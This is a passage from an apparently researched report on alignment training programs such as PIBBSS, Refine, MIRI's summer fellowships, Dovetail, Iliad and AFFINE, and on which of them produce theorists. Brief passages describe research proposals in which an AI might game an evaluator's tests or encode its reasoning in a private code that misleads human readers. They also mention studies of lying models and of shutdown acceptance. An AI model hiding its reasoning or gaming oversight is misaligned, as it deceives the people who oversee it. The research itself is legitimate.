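| Mathematical | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 |
| Empirical | 3 | 3 |
| Governance and other subjects | 2 | 2 |
| Unclassified | 0 | 3 |
| Theory, as a share of all projects | 56% | 25% |

Martín Soto did one of the mathematical projects in 2023. An updateless agent chooses a policy before it learns anything and sticks to it, even when later information makes some other action look better. Soto wanted an algorithm that would also do this for logical facts, which an agent learns by thinking instead of observing. He found one that had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones, and he worked out which properties conflict. Cecilia Wood studied whether an agent designed to optimize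 only mildly would stay that way if it could rewrite its own goals.

Guillaume Corlouer's project combined theory and simulation. He simulated a standard training method on statistical models with one or two parameters to see whether singular learning theory predicted its behaviour. The predictions held in some cases, but seemed to conflict with the simulations when training got stuck in a singular region (where many parameter settings are equivalent).

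By 2024, only one project was clearly conceptual. In it, Mateusz Bagiński, who had already worked on theory at two AI Safety Camps, examined the concepts people use to describe minds that pursue goals. Magdalena Wache gave a mathematical account of causality between levels of abstraction. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, derived further terms of a formula in singular learning theory.

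The drop from 56% to 25% may overstate the change. The three unclassified projects are described too briefly to show their methods, and if all three were theoretical, the 2024 share would be 50%. Also counting Euan McLean's work on consciousness in language models as alignment theory would raise it to 58%. Mathematical work was 17% in both years, so the apparent fall comes entirely from conceptual work. In its retrospective on 2024, PIBBSS also reports more engagement with present-day machine learning and promises a better balance between technical and theoretical projects in 2025.

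Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, noticed a similar change across PIBBSS. He gave $25,000 through its 2024 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, but warned there that it seemed to be moving from speculative basic research toward mainstream interpretability. He thought this might attract funders but would be a mistake, because the field needed somewhere for "weird ideas". The Toronto positions suggest that PrincInt did choose interpretability, though a mathematical version of it. Kosoy's call shows that it hasn't given up on agent foundations.

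### What fellows did next

In 2022, within months of the program's end, the organizers judged that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of its 20 fellows and that 6 to 10 had made interesting progress in their research. They also reported that some fellows had changed careers or research directions and that three to five long-term collaborations had begun, but said it was too early to know who would stay in alignment.

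The organizers were less happy with what fellows had published. When a commenter asked why they had praised several projects in the retrospective without linking to them, they answered that much of the work wasn't public yet. They suspected that academic habits were partly to blame, because fellows waited to publish a paper when a forum post would have reached other researchers sooner. One project from 2022, on how learning changes over an organism's development, appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024.

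For 2023 the organizers added written progress reports, a public symposium and six weeks together in Prague. Ammann and Nešić (2024), who ran that fellowship, were much more pleased with that year's research and thought that more fellows had moved into AI risk because of the program. They name several destinations, including the Astra fellowship and Apart Research, but don't say how many people went to each. The 2024 retrospective highlights six of the twelve fellows, one of whom was offered a postdoctoral position as a result of the fellowship. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10.

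PrincInt reports on its home page, *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*, that it has 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". The first three fellowships had 50 fellows in total, and a fourth fellowship of the usual size would bring that to about 70, so the figure may cover nearly everyone who has finished. Many of them came from universities, so a university placement may just mean they went back.

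None of these figures separates theorists from other researchers, and the individual careers that PrincInt mentions vary. Daniel Herrmann, a fellow in 2022, is now an assistant professor of philosophy. Jan Kirchner left neuroscience for alignment and works at Anthropic. Eleni Angelou, who wrote about the difficulties of studying language models' behaviour, has a fellowship in AI governance. Corlouer became an affiliate and studied lying in language models. Nischal Mainali seems to have moved toward theory. He applied neuroscientists' geometric methods to language models in 2023 and now helps lead the MATS stream on the physics of learning.

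### Simplex and the geometry of belief

PIBBSS's best-known success came from an affiliate, Adam Shai, who has a doctorate from Caltech and spent more than ten years studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. In April 2024 he posted "Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream", based on work he did with Paul Riechers and three others on what a network learns when it learns to predict. According to PIBBSS, it was the most upvoted research post of the year on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Shai also founded Simplex, which he runs with Riechers.

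Their theory, computational mechanics, comes from physics and is decades older than today's language models. It describes what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

A machine that prints letters might have three hidden states, A, B and C. The numbers here are only illustrative. At each step, the machine has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then prints a letter, which has an 85% chance of matching the machine's state and a 7.5% chance of being each of the other two letters.

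An observer who knows these rules but has seen no letters should give each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. Before the next letter, the machine may have moved, so the probability of state A falls to

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725

and the other two rise to about 0.114 each. Suppose the second letter is B. The observer multiplies each probability by the chance that a machine in that state would print B:

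- A: 0.7725 × 0.075 ≈ 0.058
- B: 0.114 × 0.85 ≈ 0.097
- C: 0.114 × 0.075 ≈ 0.009

Dividing by their sum gives about 36%, 59% and 5%. If the letters had come in the opposite order, the first two figures would be swapped.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every possible sequence of letters leads to a point. For some machines of this kind, the points form a fractal, with the same pattern repeating at ever smaller scales.

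A network that predicts the next letter well has to use the information in these beliefs, but it might store that information in a complicated form. Shai and his colleagues predicted that a simple linear transformation of the network's activations would reveal the arrangement of points. They could work out the arrangement in advance because they had designed the machine.

They trained a small transformer on sequences from a three-state machine and gave it no information about the hidden states. Then they fitted a linear map from its activations to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, and the pattern became clearer during training.

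This could have happened merely because the network represented the probabilities of the next letter. Another of their machines helps to rule that out. It prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows the position in the cycle and has just seen the first bit should consider 0 and 1 equally likely next, whatever the first bit was, but has to remember that bit to predict the third. The network distinguished between beliefs that implied the same next-bit probabilities, though the information was spread over several layers.

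These machines are tiny, and their designers knew every hidden state. Testing whether a large language model does the same thing is much harder because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. Still, researchers knew from the theory what to look for in advance, and much interpretability research has no such prediction to test.

### How much PIBBSS contributed

PIBBSS hosted its first full-time affiliates in January 2024, and Shai published his post on 16 April, so some of the work may have begun before the program did. PIBBSS says it greatly improved the quality and speed of his experiments. Two of the paper's authors have held roles at PIBBSS. Lucas Teixeira, a former engineer at the AI company Conjecture, directed its research. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel sits on its board, and PIBBSS credits him with bringing Riechers into AI safety.

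MATS can also claim credit for the paper because Riechers worked on it as a MATS fellow, so adding up the two programs' achievements would count it twice. PIBBSS provided money, colleagues and engineering, but neither program supplied the theory. Shai called PIBBSS probably his best research experience so far.

PIBBSS thinks senior people from theoretical fields often struggle in alignment because they have never done machine learning research, so it pairs them with engineers. It agrees with institutes such as MIRI that safety requires new theory, but it has more confidence than they do in developing that theory through experiments on current models. This approach will tend to produce work that combines theory and experiment, like the belief-state paper.

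### Established scientists and novices

Shai and Riechers already knew how to build and use a theory, so they needed an alignment problem that suited one and help with the experiments. A novice at AI Safety Camp has to learn the subject, find a problem and develop a theory, all in about 140 hours.

Some evidence from the fellowships suggests that research experience helps. In 2022, fellows with little research experience had a harder time, and the organizers decided to accept fewer applicants without graduate-level experience. The average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience, and the organizers thought the research was better. But the progress reports and the time in Prague were also new that year, so experience may explain only part of the improvement.

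Liokumovich is also an established scientist. PIBBSS thought he might not have moved into singular learning theory without the fellowship. But he had already coauthored the alignment paper on whether agents that accept shutdown in one setting will accept it in another. The fellowship didn't turn him into a theorist, but it may have helped him find a problem closer to his own mathematics, and he has talked about supervising students on it.

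Kidd makes a broader case for this kind of recruitment in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He distinguishes "Iterators", who mostly advance existing lines of research, from "Connectors", who link exploratory theory with experiments and occasionally start a new field. He says MATS produces mainly Iterators, partly because it chooses fellows to suit its mentors and not for their own ideas. Connectors take years to develop. He singles out Shai, Soto and Gabriel Weil as highlights of PIBBSS's record. Weil is a law professor who worked out how liability law could reduce AI risk. All three brought or pursued an idea of their own, but only Soto's project was theory in the sense used here.

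Simplex's theory also suited its subject unusually well, because computational mechanics is about prediction and language models learn by predicting. A scientist whose theory is about ants or legal institutions has to do much more work to adapt it to AI.

### Analogies and missing context

Such translations are the obvious weakness of PIBBSS's approach. Someone who has read about AI risk for six weeks may notice a resemblance between AI systems and the subject of their doctorate without knowing enough about AI or alignment to see where the comparison fails. Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow who had studied army ants, called his project "How not to evolve a predatory AI superorganism? Look to the ants". A sceptic could reasonably doubt that research on ants explains much about language models, but Lutz did at least test the idea, with experiments on what groups of models can do that single models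 can't.

The organizers had raised a version of this objection themselves. In 2022, they found that projects applying other sciences to present-day machine learning had the most trouble. Their results varied more, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. To apply evolutionary theory to deep learning, for example, a fellow needs a good account of how the parts of one correspond to the parts of the other, and the organizers thought none existed. Most of the fellows who made progress already knew some machine learning.

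The organizers replied that much of the fellowship doesn't depend on analogies. Philosophers and physicists already study what agents are and how complex systems behave, so those who work on agent foundations can keep their usual vocabulary and need only some encouragement to choose questions relevant to alignment. The organizers estimated that about half of the projects in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds gained momentum. They conceded that such work would mostly help alignment indirectly, by helping people predict how AI systems will behave.

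The organizers also tried to supply the missing context. Retreats included sessions on telling analogies from disanalogies, and the organizers planned to teach more machine learning. One fellow in 2023 reported learning over the summer that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over directly to artificial networks, and that some may be of no use in interpretability.

For projects on current AI systems, the organizers decided to give more weight to applicants' experience with machine learning. This should reduce the number of weak analogies, but it also favours people already closer to experimental work.

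## Refine: an incubator for new conceptual agendas

Unlike PIBBSS, Refine was for people who would invent their own alignment agendas instead of adapting ideas from another science or joining a mentor's project. Adam Shimi, whose distinction between conceptual and applied research is described in the first section, ran the three-month program once, in 2022, at the AI company Conjecture. By his count, none of the five participants met the program's goal. But nearly all of their known writing from the program was conceptual.

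### Why Shimi thought new approaches were scarce

Shimi doubted that any existing approach would solve alignment by itself. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued from the history of science that researchers often solve hard problems by combining many partial attempts. He called an attempt that fails in an informative way a "productive mistake", and recommended Hasok Chang's chapters on electrolysis and chemical atomism as examples.

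He blamed the shortage of new approaches partly on mentoring, because people who learn alignment from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's assumptions about what the problem is, and then struggle to see it any other way. He called MATS an "accelerated PhD" for this reason, and thought the AI Safety Camp he had just helped with had the same limitation.

He also thought false ideas about the entry requirements put people off. Many believed they had to read the whole alignment literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or know machine learning, though a lot of good conceptual work needs only basic mathematics and philosophy. Those who started anyway got almost no feedback, because most feedback came from other researchers, and newcomers rarely knew any.

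All of this is plausible, but Shimi had no comparison between people with mentors and people without them. He described Refine as an experiment.

When Shimi called for applicants in April 2022, he retold a story about a juggler who got his moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punching machine. Other jugglers could copy the moves but not the inspiration, and their versions looked wrong. Shimi wanted people who would look for ideas about alignment in equally unlikely places.

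### Selection and daily work

Shimi selected first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and then for understanding of the alignment problem. He chose Paul Bricman, Chin Ze Shen, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake and Linda Linsefors. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. One was fairly new to alignment, two had thought about it a good deal on their own, and two already had deep contact with the field. Linsefors had started AI Safety Camp four years earlier.

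The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the program, which ran from August to October, first in France and then at Conjecture's London office. Participants got housing, travel and a stipend, which Shimi had advertised as about $3,000 a month.

Before the program began, participants read posts by five established researchers who understood the alignment problem in different ways. They then spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and what Shimi called the epistemology of alignment, meaning how one can know anything about it. The reading included some of Shimi's own writing.

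For the remaining ten weeks, participants repeated a cycle. Each came up with an idea and discussed with Shimi its assumptions, limits and usefulness. If they saw no good way to improve or extend it, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise, the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Shimi was the only mentor. He wanted the mentor to be a generalist who could criticize almost any approach without steering people toward one.

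One of Bricman's proposals, "oversight leagues", illustrates this criticism. He suggested training an AI agent against an evaluator. The evaluator would start with examples of behaviour people wanted and learn to tell them apart from the agent's attempts to pass its tests. As the agent improved, its mistakes would become subtler, so the evaluator would have to learn more precisely what people wanted.

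Shimi objected that many different evaluators would agree with the initial examples, and that Bricman hadn't shown why training would lead to the right one. Bricman admitted that he wasn't sure it would. He pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. He was encouraged that their images are much closer to real ones than random noise is, though they still contain flaws. A better generalist mentor might have helped him answer the objection, but it is deep enough that it would trouble a specialist too.

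### What the participants wrote

LessWrong's *Refine* index of posts connected with the program lists 19 by participants. Shimi counted about 25, so the index is incomplete. For example, it lists none by Leake. Two other posts from the program's writing days, one about a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, are probably Leake's, because their titles are mostly lower-case, like those she used later.

The table classifies what is known of each person's work by the rule from the first section. For Chin, the classification relies on titles.

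| Participant | Posts in the index | Work during the program | Known work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Bricman | 8 | Conceptual | Debate between language models; mainly conceptual |
| Chin Ze Shen | 7 | Conceptual, plus guides and course reviews | Unknown |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | 3 | Conceptual | Coauthor of the belief-state paper; mixed |
| Linda Linsefors | 1 | Conceptual | Organizing AI Safety Camp |
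| Tamsin Leake | 0 | Probably conceptual | Agent foundations; mathematical |

*Hypothesis Subspace* collects the alignment proposals Bricman explored at Refine. In one of them, he suggested making a network translate its internal activations into ordinary language and back while it works, so that people could read its reasoning and perhaps correct it. He saw that the network might use the words as a private code. If it swapped "red" and "blue" in both directions, for instance, no information would be lost, but a human reader would be misled. He contributed the proposal and the objections to it, but ran no experiment.

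In *How I think about alignment* (2022), Linsefors asked how the values in a person's brain could cause an AI system to act on them. She divided the route into four parts: from the brain to the person's actions, from those actions to the AI, through the AI's processing, and out into the world. The values would have to pass through each part uncorrupted. She chose to study the brain first because it confused her most.

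She also considered a shortcut in which the AI would amplify people's actions without learning their values, as power steering amplifies the force of a driver's arms. But a driver can correct the wheel at once, and she doubted the shortcut would work if results took a long time to appear. One commenter argued that some of the content of human values may lie in culture, with the brain holding only a pointer to it. Even a perfect map of the brain would then miss that content.

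Gietelink Oldenziel mostly wrote short notes. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Refine: what helped me write more?* (2022), summarized several, including one on why an AI system's abilities might improve suddenly. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a new ability. (The figures are illustrative.)

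Chin's posts include essays on levels of goals and on treating AI safety like other engineering safety problems. Chin also wrote a review of a machine learning safety course and a newcomer's guide to the field, which are useful but aren't alignment research.

### Where they went

Leake has the clearest later record as a theorist. Leake's *Orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization* announced a European nonprofit that would work mainly on an agenda called QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. QACI aims to define mathematically a goal that would be safe to give to a superintelligent AI. Roughly, the definition picks out a question that someone received and the answer they later gave, then bases the goal on what they would have answered if the question had been different.

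In *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson built up the definitions and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. The work counts as mathematical here because its main result is a formal definition. A formal goal is only half of a solution, because Orthogonal would also need to design an AI that takes the goal as input and pursues it, as carado (2023) explained in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. In March 2026, Leake's Alignment Forum profile still described her as Orthogonal's co-founder and head of research, but a profile doesn't show how active an organization is.

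Gietelink Oldenziel's later work has more to do with PIBBSS than with Refine. In October 2022 he listed writing with Adam Shai among the things that had helped him write. He had also found it easier to write at Conjecture's office, among people interested in alignment, than at home, where no one else was. In 2024 he and Shai co-wrote the belief-state paper with others, and he sits on PIBBSS's board.

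Bricman later wrote a booklet on training language models to argue. He mapped the connections between arguments and scored them with a version of PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. He used the scores as rewards in training. He described the booklet as more conceptual than applied and called its preliminary experimental results poor. He planned follow-up work and applied to the ninth AI Safety Camp, held in 2024.

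Linsefors had coauthored a theoretical paper before Refine, but afterward she continued running AI Safety Camp, which is organizing work rather than theory. Chin's posts in the index end in November 2022. The index can't show what Chin did next because the program had closed.

Only Leake has a clear later record as a theorist, so the share of theorists is at least 20%. It would be 80% if Chin also turned out to be a theorist and Bricman and Gietelink Oldenziel were also counted.

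### Shimi's verdict

Shimi assessed the program a few weeks after it ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. He reported that two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment. He counted this as zero successes out of five.

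Shimi was pleased with much else about the program. All five participants said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told him that participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though some had already been working on it before the program. He also received negative feedback. Steven Byrnes, Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth had agreed in advance to judge at least some of the research, but Shimi's assessment doesn't include their individual verdicts.

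He thought the program had failed mainly because he hadn't designed every part of it around its goal. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for the traits that independent conceptual research requires: wanting to start on it at once, putting up with its emotional and financial difficulties, producing your own ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these criteria, but everyone had at least one weakness.

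The teaching had problems too. He had spent much of it on two of his own concepts and on feedback. In hindsight, he wished he had included more exercises, an early effort to find holes in models of alignment, and a broad tour of current research. This was a big change from his original plan, which was to teach very little so that participants would stay free of the field's assumptions. He found that he had to put a lot of effort into connecting their ideas to alignment.

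Shimi also came to doubt Refine's goal, because training people to find new approaches left the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to someone else. He preferred to work on that question himself with his epistemology team at Conjecture. The team's results at that point weren't obviously better than Refine's. In a retrospective on its first eight months, Conjecture conceded that the team's work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

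He planned no second cohort, partly because he thought MATS was already doing a great job of expanding conceptual research. In the comments, he also named PIBBSS and ARENA among the programs filling the gap. Their later records don't support this. MATS's list for winter 2023–24 has no conceptual papers, PIBBSS had far fewer conceptual projects in 2024 than in 2023, and ARENA doesn't teach conceptual research.

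### Bad design or rare ability

Shimi had named only five people as models for inventing new alignment agendas: Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes. The list could have been so short because the ability was rare, as one could also conclude from his score, or because many people had the ability but nobody had trained them. The second possibility was his reason for starting Refine.

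Five participants are too few to decide between these explanations. If each had a 10% chance of success, all five would fail 59% of the time, and even at 30% all five would fail 17% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, zero successes out of five rules out only success rates above about 45%. If Leake's agenda counts as a success, the plausible success rates range from under 1% to 72%.

Whether it should count is debatable. She had an agenda and an organization by May 2023, about six months after Shimi published his score. But Orthogonal works in agent foundations, an established field, and she said the organization largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk. Shimi might well have called the agenda her own without calling it radically different. It is also unclear how much Refine helped her.

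Her case does suggest that he measured too early. Ten weeks of generating ideas is very little time to produce an agenda that could occupy a researcher for years. The first AI Safety Camp team that studied Newcomb's problem took almost three years to finish one paper. One commenter on LessWrong, who had talked to Shimi about the program, agreed that it was too short but thought his standard was too harsh. The commenter argued that even a perfectly run program would mostly produce variations on existing approaches, and added that a longer one would need an exceptionally good person to run it.

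The evidence on selection is weaker. Shimi wanted to know whether people from outside the usual routes would have new ideas, but he recruited mostly from communities that already discussed alignment. The program therefore provides little evidence about what linguists or sociologists could do.

The effect of replacing specialist mentors with a generalist is just as hard to judge. All five participants had the same mentor, Shimi, who was still learning to manage people and who taught them his own concepts. He may have replaced the assumptions of established researchers with some of his. Finding out whether the problem was Shimi, the generalist role or the lack of time would require running the program again with similar participants and changing one of these.

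Refine asked for conceptual research and chose participants who wanted to do it. They produced conceptual work, and none of their known output from those months was empirical. Shimi's low score was for the novelty of their ideas, so it shouldn't count as evidence that trainees given a free choice move toward experiments.

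## Agent foundations programs, from MIRI's summer fellowships to today

Tamsin Leake went from Refine into agent foundations, a field that has had its own training programs since 2015. Most of them have been very small, and they recruit people who already want to do theory, so nearly all of what participants produce is theoretical. It is much harder to find out how many are still theorists a year later.

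### When one reasoner can trust another

An AI system that designs a more capable successor can't predict everything the successor will do, since otherwise it could do the same things itself. It therefore needs some general reason to trust the successor. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists this problem, called Vingean reflection, in the institute's agent foundations agenda.

One possible reason is that the successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Let both systems reason from the same axioms, T. The designer then wants to prove, for every action *a*:

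if T proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

This runs into a result from logic called Löb's theorem. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T can also prove P. A designer that could prove the line above for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. So either T is wrong about some actions, or no action is dangerous and the successor never needed to check.

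The designer can get around this by giving the successor weaker axioms. A designer that assumes T plus the claim that T is reliable can trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor must then give its own successor even weaker axioms. If the first designer starts with ten such assumptions, each building on the last, the tenth successor has none left. Researchers use the term "tiling agents" for agents that can approve successors like themselves without this decline.

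Another approach uses probability. In "Logical Induction", Scott Garrabrant and colleagues defined a kind of reasoner called a logical inductor and proved that it comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement at least about 90%. But the result covers only trust in a later version of the same reasoner. A successor might have different goals, and a person deciding whether to trust an AI system isn't a logical inductor.

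A mathematician could spend years adjusting the axioms without asking whether trust requires proof, even though people trust doctors because of their training and track record. A philosopher would probably raise that question early but might not notice that the obvious formal answer fails. A newcomer to agent foundations has to do the work of both, because most of the problems lack definitions. Dovetail calls almost all of its ideas "pre-mathematical", and its fellows' first task is to find a formalism that fits them.

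### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

MIRI began teaching such problems to newcomers in July 2015, in a free three-week program run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Applicants had an interview, and the organizers would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants.

The second program, in June 2016, lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), participants spent four days on a CFAR retreat, two on a course about MIRI's research agenda, three working on research topics together, and the last three on other activities, such as practising forecasting and talking individually with MIRI researchers. Three days of working together is too short for much research, and MIRI described the program's main purpose as building problem-solving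 skills and mathematical intuition.

The fifth and last known program took place in Bodega Bay, California, in August 2019. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers who seriously wanted to make technical progress on alignment. The organizers interviewed finalists and provided food and lodging. If all five programs were about the size of the 2016 one, they trained roughly 70 people.

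MIRI reported that the 2015 program had produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers, but didn't name them. Those three are 21% of the participants if there were 14, and a smaller share if there were more. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász would join full-time, and credited the hires to a successful fundraiser and summer workshops. Since the fellows program supplied only one full-time researcher, at least one of these two was probably recruited another way. Garrabrant went on to lead the work on logical induction, but it isn't clear that the fellows program deserves any credit for it.

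MIRI's recap doesn't name any research that began at the 2016 program. It lists about a dozen lines of work from a colloquium MIRI hosted around the same time, but that event was for established researchers. There is no public list of what the summer fellows did next. Dovetail describes Alex Altair, who now runs it, as a former MIRI fellow, though this could refer to a staff position.

MIRI kept running the program after its research focus changed. It says it focused on agent foundations from 2013 but shifted mainly to "engineering-heavy" alignment research in 2017–2020. The last three known programs took place in that period. By 2019, MIRI and CFAR were also running AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a five-day workshop with less mathematics, about every two months, while the more mathematical program ran once a year.

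### MIRI's turn to policy in 2024

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) said alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that public communication and policy change were now MIRI's top priority, though MIRI would still support some technical research.

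In June, MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team. Senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. A staff member explained in the comments that they didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the staff member still thought the field did more good than harm.

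One commenter found it hard to reconcile the new strategy with the decision to stop sponsoring research that a pause in AI development would make time for, arguing that a pause is useful only if someone uses the extra time. The same commenter wondered how Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the others were "going to eat". Another had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. This commenter thought theorists would be better off at an institution that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and choose their own agenda.

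Funding was hard to find. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a new organization, applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and got relatively little. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 dealing with MIRI's decision and then applying for grants and jobs. That August, he reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not secured a grant. He set up a page where readers could fund his research directly.

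MIRI's decision ended the best-known job in agent foundations that a newcomer could hope for, and made experienced theorists compete with beginners for grants. It didn't close a training program, since the last known summer program had been five years earlier. Demski has since taught at AI Safety Camp, MATS and AFFINE, so newcomers may find it easier to study with him now than when he worked at MIRI.

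### Dovetail

Altair started the Dovetail fellowship in autumn 2024, after leading an AI Safety Camp team as a trial. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A member of his camp team joined as the fourth fellow. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he explained that some of the applicants he rejected knew too little mathematics and others knew too much for him to help them.

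The Long-Term Future Fund gave Altair $60,000. He paid fellows $25 an hour and by mid-February had spent about $24,000 on wages for roughly 1,000 hours of research, or 250 per fellow. The fellows wrote four posts explaining existing research, two with small original results, and two setting out ideas they had not yet formalized. They published no papers because, in Altair's view, they did not yet have results worth publishing in one.

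He thought newcomers needed about three months to learn the field, which was the whole length of the program, so he extended it by four months. He also blamed himself for letting all four fellows choose separate projects, because they collaborated less than they might have and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of each. He admitted that he had not produced a result of his own in three years of research, which raises a reasonable doubt about whether such a program can teach people to get results. The program did keep people on theory, though, since none of the eight posts seems to report an experiment.

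Dovetail funded its next round of hiring, in 2025, with a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Alfred Harwood led the group with Altair. They planned to take about four to six people for a ten-week fellowship, which some could extend to a year. Pay was £36,000 a year pro rata, or about £6,900 for ten weeks full-time. After two interviews, applicants were paid £200 to spend six to ten hours on a research proposal, which they defended in a third interview. The proposal tests much more directly than a coding test or a CV whether someone can turn a vague idea into a workable mathematical question.

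Dovetail listed talks by five fellows from that cohort in January and February 2026, with more to follow. Jonathan Richens and colleagues had shown that a policy capable of achieving every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. Santiago Cifuentes presented an extension of their theorem that covers policies involving chance and environments the agent can only partly observe. Winter Cross spoke about the structure of robust policies, and Léo Cymbalista gave an introduction to computational mechanics. Cifuentes's result looks more definite than anything from the first cohort, perhaps because he started from a theorem that others had already proved.

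### Iliad

Iliad's programs are newer and much larger. They grew out of the Research Residency, a six-week pilot with PIBBSS that paid $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority (*Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, 2025). PIBBSS wanted participants to win philanthropic funding afterward and continue their research, in some cases by founding new groups. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the organizers split the pilot into a taught course, the Iliad Intensive, and a research fellowship.

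The Intensive normally lasts four weeks, with about six and a half hours of teaching a day. Students get $5,000 for travel and housing. Iliad describes it as similar to ARENA, but with more mathematics and less coding. On the reinforcement learning day, for example, students can work through ARENA's programming exercises or prove that standard learning algorithms converge.

The first course, in April 2026, had 16 students from 40 applicants, so it was far easier to get into than ARENA or MATS. One person who asked about the requirements had taken university calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organizer told them that this background would probably have been enough in April, but couldn't promise that it would be enough later.

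Iliad (2026) then released the teaching materials, which about 20 people helped write. One day covers agent foundations proper, including Löb's theorem, tiling agents, logical induction and decision theory, each of which could fill a course. Other days cover related theory, such as idealized agents and whether different minds form the same abstractions, but several are about deep learning and interpretability, and one introduces machine learning engineering. Participants generally recommended the course, though some found the teaching uneven and some questioned the choice of topics.

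A reader's objection to Iliad's agent foundations notes shows why mathematical strength isn't enough. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay $1 for each swap she likes. A trader can sell her three swaps that leave her with the fruit she started with and $3 less. The notes concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if its preferences fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The reader objected that this is disputed. The conclusion assumes that every pair of options is comparable, which a student can miss even if she finds the arithmetic easy. The usual counterexample is an agent that has no preference either way between some options, yet avoids losses by never accepting anything worse than what it has already turned down.

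The Iliad Fellowship is for people with a doctorate in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, or equivalent research experience. Fellows work with a mentor for 11 to 14 weeks in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and the London fellowship that began in September offers $6,000 a month for travel and housing. *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) describes the intended product as a research proposal. This suits theory better than a deadline for results does, but a successful fellow may finish without a theorem. Iliad looks for mentors who have connected deep mathematics with empirical machine learning, so much of the later work will probably combine theory and experiment.

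Iliad has expanded quickly. It announced Intensives for April, June, August, September, October and November 2026. Its summer fellowship ran from June to August, and another started in September. Iliad then added three more, starting in October, November and December, because it believes there is little time left before very powerful AI arrives. It has not published the size of any fellowship cohort or any results from the summer fellowship.

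### AFFINE

AFFINE, which had struggled to fund former MIRI researchers in 2024, held its first seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at a château near Prague, and covered food and lodging. The seminar had 30 participants and, by the end, 19 mentors, including Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Linda Linsefors. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to join remotely.

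The organizers wanted participants to think about the whole alignment problem without trying to finish anything. This proved surprisingly difficult, according to *AFFINE a retrospective*, because participants assumed the organizers were secretly judging them on output and tried to work out what would impress them. The organizers eventually told them to do ambitious theory and nothing empirical, and to avoid any problem they could make significant headway on in a month. Halfway through, they held a compulsory meeting to complain of too much presentable output, which one participant wrote was unlike anything they had seen at other events.

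Participants did most of the teaching. They used an app to mark which topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. This lets a few good mentors support more people, but beginners can pass on mistakes, and someone who has misunderstood a philosophical argument may still explain it fluently.

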